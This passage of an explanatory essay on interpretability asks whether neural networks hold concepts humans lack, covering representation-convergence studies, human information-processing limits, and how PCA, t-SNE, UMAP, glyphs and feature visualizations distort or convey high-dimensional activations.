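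John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, in online essays from 2020 and 2021. It holds that most things can be summarised by the small amount of information about them that affects distant objects, that these summaries are roughly the concepts people already use, and that a wide variety of learning systems will find them too. For example, a box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost nothing about them affects distant objects except a few totals and averages, such as temperature and pressure.

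The claim about people could be false even if the rest of the hypothesis is true. Networks could all learn the same summaries and also share finer ones that people have never needed. Such a hypothesis gives good reason to expect networks to have a concept of a tree, but much less reason to expect everything they use to recognise one to be familiar to people.

### How much agreement survives closer tests

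Similarity scores can rise for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that some common measures give positive scores even to unrelated representations, and higher scores when the activation vectors have more dimensions. Reporting only the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the score further, particularly for deep networks. To correct for these effects, they repeatedly shuffled which input went with which, redid the whole calculation each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The apparent convergence in overall layout then largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, but agreement about the distances between them did not.

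Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original comparison between vision and language used only 1,024 picture–caption pairs. With so few, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both networks because there are few other cars. In a larger collection, its nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision network, but a caption about the same model of car in the language network. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the overlap between a vision network and a language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision networks or two language networks was still between 0.35 and 0.62.

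Agreement between vision and language networks held steady when the nearest 1% of the collection counted as neighbours instead. The networks share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. More detailed captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. The newest language networks in the study did not continue the rise that Huh and colleagues had reported, at least when ranked by tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

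The dispute continues. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement about relations extends to the overall layout after all, but weakens when distances must match more exactly. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that neighbour overlap ignores distances, which the original theory predicts should match. The evidence supports a rough shared layout but not a single shared representation.

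Translation is a more demanding test, because it has to work for individual texts. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied networks that turn a whole passage into one vector, called an embedding. They trained a translator to convert one network's embeddings into another's. They gave it a million passages embedded by the first network and a million different passages embedded by the second, so it had no matching pairs to learn from. They trained it to produce vectors that resembled the second network's own, to return close to the original vector after translating there and back, and to preserve similarities between passages.

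They then tested whether a translated vector was closest to the second network's embedding of the same passage, out of 8,192 candidates. For one pair of networks, it was in 99% of cases, compared with almost none without translation. Another pair's accuracy fell from 95% on the kind of text used in training to 8% on medical records, while one closely matched pair stayed at 100%. So text networks can share enough geometry for a program to align them without a dictionary. But all of these networks had learned from human writing, which makes their agreement easier to explain.

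### What a similarity score leaves out

The invented network from earlier, with its rabbit, mouse, carrot and cheese, shows that a score can miss a difference in a single concept. Its third number held a distinction for which English may have no word. A second network that stored only the first two numbers would lack that concept. Yet by straight-line distance, the nearest neighbour of "rabbit" would be "mouse" in both networks, and that of "carrot" would be "cheese", so the score with one neighbour per word would be a perfect 1.

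A low score can also mislead. Multiplying the first network's third number by ten, as in the earlier stretching example, leaves the network's output unchanged. But it changes every word's nearest neighbour, with "carrot" now nearest to "rabbit", so the score falls to 0 even though the network has lost no concept.

Networks can also converge with each other without converging with people, for example if several learn the same non-robust features, which people do not see. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues discuss brains only briefly, so their evidence is mainly about similarity between networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that, without an account of what determines a representation's content, alignment could partly reflect coincidental correlations.

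A more direct approach is to ask how far familiar concepts account for a network's decisions. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score for this:

completeness = (accuracy from the concept scores alone − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

If a network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and a list of human concepts is enough for 70% accuracy, then completeness is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. The missing 0.25 could come from a machine-only concept or from a familiar one missing from the list. A score of 1 would be evidence against a machine-only concept, provided that the directions used for the human concepts represent the concepts they are labelled with.

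### Whether scale closes the gap

Hewitt and colleagues consider the argument that the difference between human and machine concepts will eventually disappear as models get larger. In a few years, language models went from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry, code and emails. If the set of concepts that people and models share keeps growing at this rate, the argument goes, the concepts that only one of them has should dwindle and disappear.

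Hewitt and colleagues expect adversarial examples to persist, and reply that people will still be unable to reason about them or to explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response. More importantly, systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, point towards superhuman performance. Hewitt and colleagues expect such systems to widen the gap between people and machines, because people do not yet know how to do what they can do.

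The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of knowledge. Better poetry and code show that machines are acquiring more of what people know, but machines can gain knowledge that people lack at the same time. Still, Hewitt and colleagues infer new concepts too quickly from superhuman ability. A chess program could beat every human by applying familiar concepts to far more positions. To show that it has a new concept, researchers would have to find a distinction it uses that familiar concepts do not capture.

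### Unlearned and unlearnable

A concept may be easy to teach even if nobody has it yet. Hewitt and colleagues describe chess concepts from AlphaZero as "alien, but learnable", because grandmasters later learned them. They also borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn, with help, what is just beyond their present ability.

Calling a concept unlearnable is a much stronger claim, because it covers every possible learner, teaching method and tool. The experiments on non-robust features and metamers cannot support it, since neither tried to teach people anything. Software could, for instance, amplify a faint texture until people saw it, but a separate experiment would have to test whether they could then learn to sort images by it. Similarity scores between networks cannot support the claim either, because they involve no human learners.

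The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for such limits in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI*, first released in 2019. He claims that advanced systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions both accurately and comprehensibly, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations. A complete account of a large network's decision would include a vast number of calculations, and shortening it makes it less accurate. Human memory and intelligence also limit which explanations people can understand.

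Yampolskiy's argument applies more strongly to complete explanations of decisions than to individual concepts. We understand temperature without tracking individual molecules, and someone can understand a machine's concept well enough to apply it without following every calculation behind it. The physicist David Deutsch made a more general counterargument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), before Yampolskiy's paper. He argues that people can understand anything that can be understood, because they can work through an explanation in steps and use writing and computers to extend their memory. On this view, a more intelligent machine may be faster and remember more, but people could still understand anything it understands.

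Deutsch's reply is persuasive about what is possible in principle, but it sets no limit on how long understanding might take. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 76 years to finish an explanation ten billion words long, even if every sentence were clear.

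## How much information a person can take in

A word can tell a reader a lot or almost nothing. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured the information in a message by how much uncertainty it removes. His unit, the bit, is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose a lamp flashes once a second in one of eight equally likely colours. Someone who missed a flash could find out its colour with three yes-or-no questions, each halving the possibilities, so a flash carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If some colours are more likely than others, the average is lower:

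H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each colour. A lamp that flashes red 99% of the time and green otherwise carries only 0.08 bits per flash, because the watcher can nearly always guess the colour in advance.

The watcher's eyesight also limits how much information gets through. If the eight colours look like only four to them, each flash can convey at most 2 bits. Channel capacity is the highest rate at which information can get through reliably with the best possible choice of signals. At one flash a second, the capacity here is 2 bits a second, and adding colours that the watcher can't distinguish from those four would not raise it.

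### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that one colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million in each eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Yet people seem to use only about 10 bits a second to decide what to do, roughly a hundred-millionth as much.

Measuring behaviour in bits requires a task, because the task determines which differences count. In typing, for example, it matters which key is struck but not how hard. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about 1 bit for someone who knows the text so far, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists seem to rely on this predictability, since they slow down sharply when copying random letters.

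Zheng and Meister made similar calculations for tasks that depend less on fast fingers:

| Task | Calculation | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Following a narrated presentation | 160 words a minute × 5 characters × 1 bit | 13 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |

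The last three rows come from record performances. Games give similar rates. A professional StarCraft player can make 1,000 actions a minute in battle, which is about 17 bits a second at 1 bit per action. Zheng and Meister give about 7 bits a second for expert Tetris, although their own inputs (36 equally likely placements, at three or four pieces a second) imply between 16 and 21. They also list 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects in a brief flash. The figure of ten bits a second therefore stands for estimates between about five and fifty.

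Speech seems faster than typing. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found that 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second on average. They multiplied the information in a syllable by the number of syllables spoken a second. A syllable carries 5 to 8 bits, according to the CNRS press release *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, which equals a choice among 32 to 256 equally likely syllables. People speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information. Language Magazine quotes Dan Dediu, one of the researchers, as saying that Japanese and Spanish speakers produce about 50% more syllables a second than Vietnamese and Thai speakers.

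Part of the gap between 39 and 13 bits a second comes from different speaking speeds. A narrator reading 160 words a minute produces roughly four English syllables a second, while *Professional or Amateur*, a paper on how the brain assembles speech, gives an average of about six across languages. The rest comes from how each calculation treats predictability. Coupé and colleagues account for how well one syllable in a word predicts the next, but not for grammar or subject matter. Their method counts "much" as several bits even after "thank you very", when a listener hardly needs to hear it. The estimate of 1 bit per character assumes a reader who uses much more of the preceding text. The lower figure is therefore closer to the information a listener gains from speech they are following.

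### What the estimate leaves out

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister omit the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or catch themselves when they trip. He said that including these signals would give a far higher rate, but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* estimates the information rate of movement at about 465 bits a second. Paradromics makes brain implants and has a commercial interest in high data rates. The estimate counts 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions, ten times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465). This treats every position as equally likely and unrelated to the one before, although an arm that was raised a tenth of a second ago is probably still raised. The true rate for movement may well exceed 10 bits a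 second, but this calculation does not show by how much.

Jiang (2026) suggests in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* that the brain could contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that existing measurements miss, because they all come from people acting through ordinary bodies on fixed tasks. Jiang leaves open how large such a stream would be. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador is more pessimistic. He told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could bypass the limit on conscious thought.

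Jiang distinguishes an interface's capacity from the rate at which a person can use the information it carries, which is his most useful point for anyone designing a way to read activations. A screen can change millions of pixels sixty times a second without its viewer learning any faster. Controls have a similar limit. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people using a mouse achieved about 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second, so giving them a thousand sliders would not let them adjust a network a thousand times faster.

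### How many values, and how many at once

People also confuse values they see or hear one at a time. The psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviewed experiments on absolute judgement, in which a person receives one stimulus and has to identify it from a known set. Listeners almost never confused two or three tones. Once the set had about six tones, adding more led to more mistakes, and listeners' answers gave no more information about which tone they had heard.

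| What varied | Bits per judgement | Equivalent number of perfectly recognised values |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | 9 or 10 |
| Pitch and loudness together | 3.1 | 8 or 9 |
| Position of a dot in a square | 4.6 | 24 |
| Six properties of a sound together | 7.2 | about 150 |

Readers may learn little more from a chart that shows a feature's strength in fifty shades of grey than from one that uses six. A key beside the chart helps because people can distinguish many more shades when they compare them directly. Some people are also exceptions. Miller noted that someone with absolute pitch may be able to name 50 or 60 tones.

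People take in more information when a signal varies along several dimensions at once, but less than the total they would get from each dimension separately. Listeners get 2.5 bits from pitch alone and 2.3 from loudness alone, but only 3.1 from the two together, rather than 4.8. When sounds varied in six properties, each with five values, 15,625 sounds were possible, but listeners could identify only the equivalent of about 150.

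How well two dimensions work together depends partly on whether people can attend to one and ignore the other. If they can, the dimensions are separable, like the size of a circle and the angle of a line inside it. Hue and brightness are integral, which means people tend to perceive them together as a single colour. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors points out that nobody can give an object a hue without also giving it a brightness.

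Wendell Garner and Gary Felfoldy (1970) measured the effect by timing people as they sorted cards. When each card had a single patch of colour, people sorted by lightness more slowly if the colour's strength also varied at random, even though they were trying to ignore it. They sorted faster if the two varied in step. When lightness varied on one patch and colour strength on another, the interference largely disappeared. A display that uses hue for one feature and brightness for another therefore makes each feature harder to read separately, but it may still suit a reader who wants to see whether two activations match overall.

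A reader who compares features also has to remember some of them while looking at others. Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), argued that people can hold about four items in mind when they cannot rehearse or group them. One test briefly shows coloured squares, then asks whether a particular square has changed. If a person remembers K of the N squares and guesses about the others, we can remove the guesses by subtracting false alarms from correct detections:

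K = N × (share of changes detected − share of false alarms)

With eight squares, someone who detects 60% of changes and wrongly reports a change 10% of the time remembers about four squares (8 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 4). Some researchers think memory has no fixed number of slots but gets gradually less precise as the number of items grows. On either view, a person cannot think about all the features in a chart of 100 active features at once. Keeping the chart visible helps, because the reader can look back at a feature instead of remembering it, but each look takes time.

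### One activation in 109 minutes

An activation of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, occupies 65,536 bits. A person would need about 109 minutes to take it in at 10 bits a second, or 28 minutes at 39 bits a second. The two and a half million numbers behind the line about the carrot would take 46 days at 10 bits a second.

These times assume that every stored bit matters, and most of them probably don't. Zheng and Meister ignore whether a keystroke lasts 91 or 92 milliseconds, because the text comes out the same. The last few bits of a number in an activation are often just as irrelevant, so engineers can often store each number in 8 bits with little effect on the model's output. The numbers also depend on one another, so anyone who knew the usual patterns could predict some of them from the rest.

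Describing the features instead of the numbers could save far more. Suppose a network represents 100,000 features, of which 100 are present in this activation. There are about 2¹¹³⁶ ways to choose 100 features from 100,000, so saying which ones are present takes about 1,136 bits. Giving each a strength on an eight-step scale adds 300 bits. At 10 bits a second, a person would need about two and a half minutes to take in the total of 1,436 bits. This assumes that the reader already knows all 100,000 features, and anything in the activation that the features do not capture is lost.

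Sometimes a person needs only one bit of information, such as whether the model plans to end its couplet on "rabbit". The answer is yes or no however many numbers represent the plan, but someone has to think of the question first.

### What chess masters remember

The two-and-a-half-minute estimate depends on what the reader already knows, and in chess such knowledge can make a large difference. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, all three remembered only a few, and the master no longer had an advantage.

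Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view, and recorded when they glanced back at it. Pieces that a player placed less than about two seconds apart usually came from the same glance. They used this gap to divide the pieces recalled in the memory task into groups, or chunks. The master's chunks were larger and often formed familiar patterns, such as a castled king behind its pawns. He also recalled somewhat more chunks than the others, which a strictly fixed limit on the number of chunks would not predict.

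Fernand Gobet and Simon repeated the experiments in the 1990s with more players and a computer display. They again found the two-second gap, but their masters' chunks were considerably larger than in 1973, possibly because the original players had to pick up real pieces and could hold only a few in one hand. When Gobet and Simon pooled results from several studies, masters did have a small advantage on random boards. This still fits the chunking account, because a random board contains some familiar patterns by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will find more of them.

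Skill at chess takes years to acquire, but K. Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon (1980) watched a similar skill develop from the beginning. A student could at first repeat about seven random digits. After about 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79. He was a runner and remembered many groups of digits as running times, such as a near-record time for the mile. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

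Practice gave him a large stock of patterns, so that each item he held in mind stood for more digits, but it did not improve his memory for everything. Similarly, the typist slows down on random letters and the master struggles with random boards because the usual patterns they have learned no longer help. This suggests that a person could learn to take in more of an activation at a glance if its patterns recur often enough to learn. The student's failure with letters also suggests that practice on one network might not help much with another that uses different patterns.

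Human language may itself be adapted to such limits. In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, Futrell and Hahn (2025) simulated codes that keep predictive information low. Predictive information is the amount that the earlier part of a message tells a listener about the later part, which is roughly how much the listener has to remember. The resulting codes split messages into nearly independent groups of features and expressed each group in one place, much as words and phrases do. Text from real languages also had lower predictive information than comparison versions. A notation for activations might therefore be easier to read if it kept interdependent features close together, so that a reader could deal with one group before starting the next.

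### When a concept is beyond human bandwidth

A claim that something exceeds human bandwidth makes sense if it includes a deadline. Suppose a language model writes 50 tokens a second while a person monitors it at 10 bits a second. The person can take in 0.2 bits per token, enough for one yes-or-no answer every five tokens. They cannot follow everything in the activations as the text appears, however good the display is. They can check a sample, slow the model down or let software choose what to show them. Even an English translation of the activations takes time to read, and the model may finish writing before the person finishes reading it.

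When a person has no time limit, the size of an activation is a poor guide to whether they could understand a concept in it. A 12-megapixel photograph with 24 bits per pixel contains 288 million bits before compression, over four thousand times as many as the activation above, yet people recognise a friend in one almost immediately. Their visual system has already learned to pick out faces, so they don't have to read the pixels one by one. No one has a comparable skill for activations, but people might acquire one for some kinds of display, as users of sensory substitution devices learn to interpret images conveyed through sound or touch.

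People can fail to grasp a concept even when it takes very little bandwidth to convey. A green or red light could report, in a single bit, whether a photograph contains a particular faint pattern that classifiers use to recognise cats. Someone watching the light would know which photographs contain the pattern but still be unable to see it.

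## Pictures of high-dimensional representations

To see how thousands of activations relate to one another, researchers usually draw each one as a dot on a page, with similar activations close together. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in 4,096 dimensions, but a page has only two, so the drawing has to leave out some information. The common methods differ mainly in what they try to keep.

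### Choosing the angle of view

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps as much of the data's spread as it can, rather like turning a wire sculpture in front of a lamp until its shadow is as wide as possible. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the average activation from every activation, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
2. Find the direction *w*, of length 1, that makes Σ(x · w)² largest, where x stands for each activation in turn. The points vary most along this direction.
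3. Among all the directions at right angles to it, find the one along which the points vary most.
4. Use each activation's scores along these two directions as its position on the page.

In the invented network with three numbers per activation, the average of the four words is (0, 0, 2), and PCA gives these positions:

| Word | Activation minus the average | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
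|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | (2, −1, −1) | 2.12 | 1.22 |
| mouse | (1, −2, 1) | 2.12 | −1.22 |
| carrot | (−1, 2, −1) | −2.12 | 1.22 |
| cheese | (−2, 1, 1) | −2.12 | −1.22 |

The horizontal direction, (0.71, −0.71, 0), separates animals from foods and accounts for 75% of the spread. The vertical direction, (0.41, 0.41, −0.82), separates "rabbit" and "carrot" from "mouse" and "cheese" and accounts for the other 25%. These four points happen to lie in a plane, so the drawing loses no information. If we kept only the horizontal direction, "rabbit" and "mouse" would land on the same spot.

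Real activations are rarely so flat. *Network Approaches for Charting the Transcriptomic and Epigenetic Landscape*, a review of methods for gene data, notes that PCA is not very useful for drawing data that varies in many directions. If 4,096 directions shared the variation equally, any two would hold only about 0.05% of it. Even the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters twists through six dimensions, so distant parts of it could appear to touch in a two-dimensional picture.

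A PCA drawing also depends on the scale of each number. The earlier example multiplied the invented network's third number by ten without changing the network's output. After that change, 96% of the spread lies along a direction that separates "rabbit" and "carrot" from "mouse" and "cheese". The most prominent direction in a PCA plot may therefore have little effect on the network's output.

### Drawing neighbourhoods

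Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, mostly give up on distances and try to keep each point's neighbours close to it. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It first turns the distance *d* between two activations *i* and *j* into a probability:

p(j given i) = exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²) ÷ (the sum of the same term over all points other than i)

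This is the chance that someone standing at *i* would pick *j* if they chose a neighbour at random and strongly preferred close ones. The width σ differs from point to point. The user controls it through a setting called perplexity, which equals 2 to the power H, where H is the uncertainty of the choice in bits. A perplexity of 30 makes the choice as uncertain as one among 30 equally likely neighbours. The program then averages the chance of picking *j* from *i* with that of picking *i* from *j*, and scales the averages to add up to 1 over all pairs. We call the result p.

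Next, the program scatters dots on the page and calculates a matching value q for each pair from the distance *e* between its dots:

q = (1 + e²)⁻¹ ÷ (the sum of the same term over all pairs)

It moves the dots little by little to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ p log(p ÷ q)

Because each term is multiplied by p, misplacing close neighbours adds the most to the sum. Two neighbours drawn too far apart, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, add 0.023. A pair with p = 0.00001 adds almost nothing wherever its dots are. The gap between two distant clusters in the picture therefore depends only weakly on the data.

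UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville released in 2018, starts from a graph. As *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* explains, it links each point to its nearest neighbours with weighted connections, then arranges the dots to minimise the cross-entropy between that graph and a similar one on the page. If v is the strength of a connection in the data and w its strength on the page, both between 0 and 1, the quantity to minimise is

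Σ [v log(v ÷ w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v) ÷ (1 − w))]

The term starting with v penalises drawing connected points far apart, and the term starting with (1 − v) penalises drawing unconnected points close together. For example, an unconnected pair (v = 0) adds 2.3 if its dots almost touch (w = 0.9), but only 0.1 if they are well apart (w = 0.1).

The two methods may be more alike than these formulas suggest. *qSNE*, a paper on a faster version of t-SNE, attributes the differences between them to settings and approximations. According to *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, changing t-SNE's perplexity setting can produce plots of the same data with very different numbers of clusters.

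### Why no setting can fix the distances

Two points fit on a line, three points that are all equally far apart need a plane, and four need three-dimensional space, where they form a pyramid with triangular faces. In general, *n* such points need *n* − 1 dimensions, so 1,000 need 999.

To see why, put one of the 1,000 points at zero and let all the distances be 1. The other 999 points are then arrows of length 1. The squared distance between any two of them is 1 + 1 − 2(a · b). This must equal 1, so every pair has a dot product of 0.5. If we multiply each arrow by its own number c and add the results, the squared length of the sum is ½Σc² + ½(Σc)², which is zero only if every c is zero. No arrow is therefore a combination of the others, so the 999 arrows span 999 dimensions.

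When *n* points are all equally far apart in the data, the error in drawing them on a flat page grows with *n*. Let *d* be the smallest distance between any two dots on the page and *D* the largest. Discs of radius d/2 around the dots cannot overlap, and they all fit inside one disc of radius D + d/2. Comparing the areas shows that D is at least (√n − 1)/2 times d. With 1,000 dots, the largest distance on the page is therefore at least 15 times the smallest.

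This case is closer to real activations than it may seem. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the tips of 1,000 random arrows of length 1 typically lie between 1.40 and 1.43 apart. A flat map would place some tips close together and others far apart, even though the actual distances between them are nearly equal.

How many dimensions would be enough? William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that any *n* points can move to *k* dimensions with every squared distance changing by at most a fraction ε, however many dimensions they started with. The standard bound says that this is possible whenever

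k ≥ 4 ln n ÷ (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 1,000 points and ε = 0.5, this gives about 332 dimensions. This ε allows large errors, since a distance can shrink to 71% of its true value or grow to 122%.

The usual proof projects the points onto random directions. Each direction gives a noisy estimate of the squared distance between two points, and averaging over many directions reduces the noise. The typical error is as large as the squared distance with two directions, but about 8% of it with 332, which is small enough for the estimates for all 499,500 pairs to be within 50% of the true squared distances at once.

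The lemma gives a sufficient number of dimensions, but particular data may need fewer. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) uses a slightly different version of the bound to calculate that 10,000 points with 20% error would require at least 1,842 dimensions, but the formula shows only that 1,842 are enough. The disc argument is better evidence against flat maps because it rules out an accurate one for equidistant points.

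### Maps of cells and an elephant

The most thorough measurements of these errors come from biology, where researchers describe each cell by the activity of hundreds or thousands of genes and then map the cells. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data with its 30 nearest on t-SNE and UMAP maps. The average Jaccard distance, which is the share of cells in either list that are not in both, was consistently above 0.7, corresponding to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. They also ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the maps had a correlation of 0.4 or less with those in the data.

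They then looked for groups of three to eight cells that were all equally far apart. In some groups the distances were all small and in others all large, but the groups looked equally scattered on the map. The ratio of the largest to the smallest distance rose by a factor of 4 to 200. In another test, two methods of merging datasets mixed the cells about equally well, but UMAP showed the cells well mixed for one method and separate for the other.

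Chari and Pachter showed how arbitrary the shapes are by building a program that arranges cells in the outline of an elephant while preserving some of the distances between them. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data.

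Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected that conclusion, because both measures concern distances and the maps have another purpose. A cell's neighbours on the map belonged to the same cell type over 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time for the elephant and a flat PCA map. Even t-SNE and UMAP recovered fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the original data, so the cells that replaced the rest were mostly of the same type. The type labels came from earlier clustering of the same kind of data, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, but the result also held in simulated data with known types.

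Both sides agree that these maps distort distances and that researchers should not base calculations on them. Lause and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, such as that two clusters are separate, and then testing these in the original data. This advice seems right to us for activations too. But biologists can often compare a cluster with a known cell type, while someone searching for a machine-only concept has no label for it. They would have to measure whether the cluster is separate in the original activations and test whether the network uses the difference.

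*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a software package that displays the distortion in t-SNE and UMAP plots. It notes that these plots can exaggerate differences between clusters, lose differences in density, and show nonexistent paths between groups.

### Lines, faces and other symbols

Some displays keep every dimension by drawing each item as more than a single point. In a parallel coordinates plot, which Alfred Inselberg developed for data analysis in the 1980s, each dimension has its own vertical axis, and the axes stand side by side. An item becomes a zigzag line that crosses each axis at the height of the item's value in that dimension. The line for "rabbit" might start high on the first axis, drop on the second and rise on the third.

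A parallel coordinates plot shows every dimension, but people can easily compare only axes that are next to each other. With 4,096 axes, only 4,095 of the about 8.4 million pairs are adjacent. The individual numbers in a residual stream are also largely arbitrary, so the axes would have to represent features to be worth reading.

Jing Li, Jean-Bernard Martens and Jarke van Wijk (2010) tested how well 25 people could judge the correlation between two variables. With scatterplots, people could reliably distinguish twice as many levels of correlation as with parallel-coordinate plots. They also tended to report negative correlations in the parallel-coordinate plots, perhaps because crossing lines draw attention.

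In 1973, Herman Chernoff proposed drawing each item as a cartoon face, with up to 18 variables controlling features such as mouth width, eye size and eyebrow slant. He hoped to use people's skill at telling faces apart. A Chernoff face is one kind of glyph, a small symbol whose shape shows several values. Another is the star glyph, which has a spoke for each variable, with longer spokes for larger values.

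Faces have worked less well in experiments than Chernoff hoped. He and Haseeb Rizvi (1975) found that assigning the variables to different facial features could change people's error rate in sorting the faces by about 25%. Christopher Morris, David Ebert and Penny Rheingans (2000) found that people had to search through the faces one at a time. Michael Lee, Rachel Reilly and Marcus Butavicius (2003) asked people questions about whole datasets and found that maps that placed similar items close together worked clearly better than faces or star glyphs.

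The features of a face are also hard to attend to separately, much like the hue and brightness of a colour, so a raised eyebrow can change how a mouth looks. A bigger obstacle for activations is that each face shows only 18 variables, so one activation of 4,096 numbers would need 228 faces.

### Images generated from a network

Dots, lines and faces show how activations differ, but a person still has to work out what a difference means. For networks that process images, researchers can ask for a picture of what a unit responds to. (A unit here is usually a channel, a set of neurons that apply the same test to every part of an image.) The method is called feature visualization. It starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever way raises the unit's activation *a* fastest:

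new pixels = old pixels + step size × (rate of change of *a* with each pixel)

After many steps, the noise may resemble fur or wheels. The metamers described earlier are made by a similar process, but the goal there is to match the activations that a particular image produces.

Without constraints, the result usually looks like noise, because networks respond strongly to faint patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore blur the image between steps, or shift and rotate it slightly so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. A newer method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. It fixes the strength of each wave at its level in a typical photograph and adjusts only how the waves line up. Such constraints make the images easier to recognise, but they also make it harder to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the constraint, and a method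 designed to remove faint textures will hide any that the network relies on.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) combines generated images with a map. Its example is InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier from 2014. The procedure runs one million photographs through the network and records the activation at one random patch of each photograph. Each activation may have 512 numbers. UMAP arranges the activations on a page, and a grid divides the page into cells. The procedure then averages the activations in each cell and generates an image to represent the average.

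To generate that image, the program adjusts the pixels until their activation *h* points in nearly the same direction as the average *v*. It maximises

(h · v) × (cosine of the angle between h and v)ⁿ

A larger *n* makes the direction more important than the size of the activation. Each cell also shows the name of the class that its average activation most supports.

In a middle layer of InceptionV1, one corner of the atlas shows eyes, fur and noses. Below them are animals' backs, then legs and feet on different surfaces, then bare ground that merges into beaches and water. Sand and water are separate in this layer, but in a later layer they appear together in one image that supports the class "sandbar". For "fireboat", the atlas shows windows, cranes and water. The atlas also helped to explain why adding a picture of a baseball can change the network's classification from "grey whale" to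 "great white shark". This is more useful evidence than an attractive map because it concerns the network's behaviour on a new image, although it is a single chosen example.

The atlas can only show activations that occur in the photographs, so a feature that rarely appears in them may be missing. UMAP also introduces errors, so a path that looks smooth on the page, such as the one along which the number of fruits in the images increases, may not be smooth in the network's latent space. If a concept forms a curve, as character counts do in Claude, the average of several points on it lies off the curve, and the image generated from that average may depict an activation that no photograph produces.

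### Generated images against photographs

Displaying the photographs that activate a unit most is a much simpler way to show what it responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used such photographs as a baseline when testing whether people can use feature visualizations, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 beside others that activated it least, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

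Participants were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% of the time with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts in such networks did no better than other people, and choosing units known for their clear visualizations made no significant difference.

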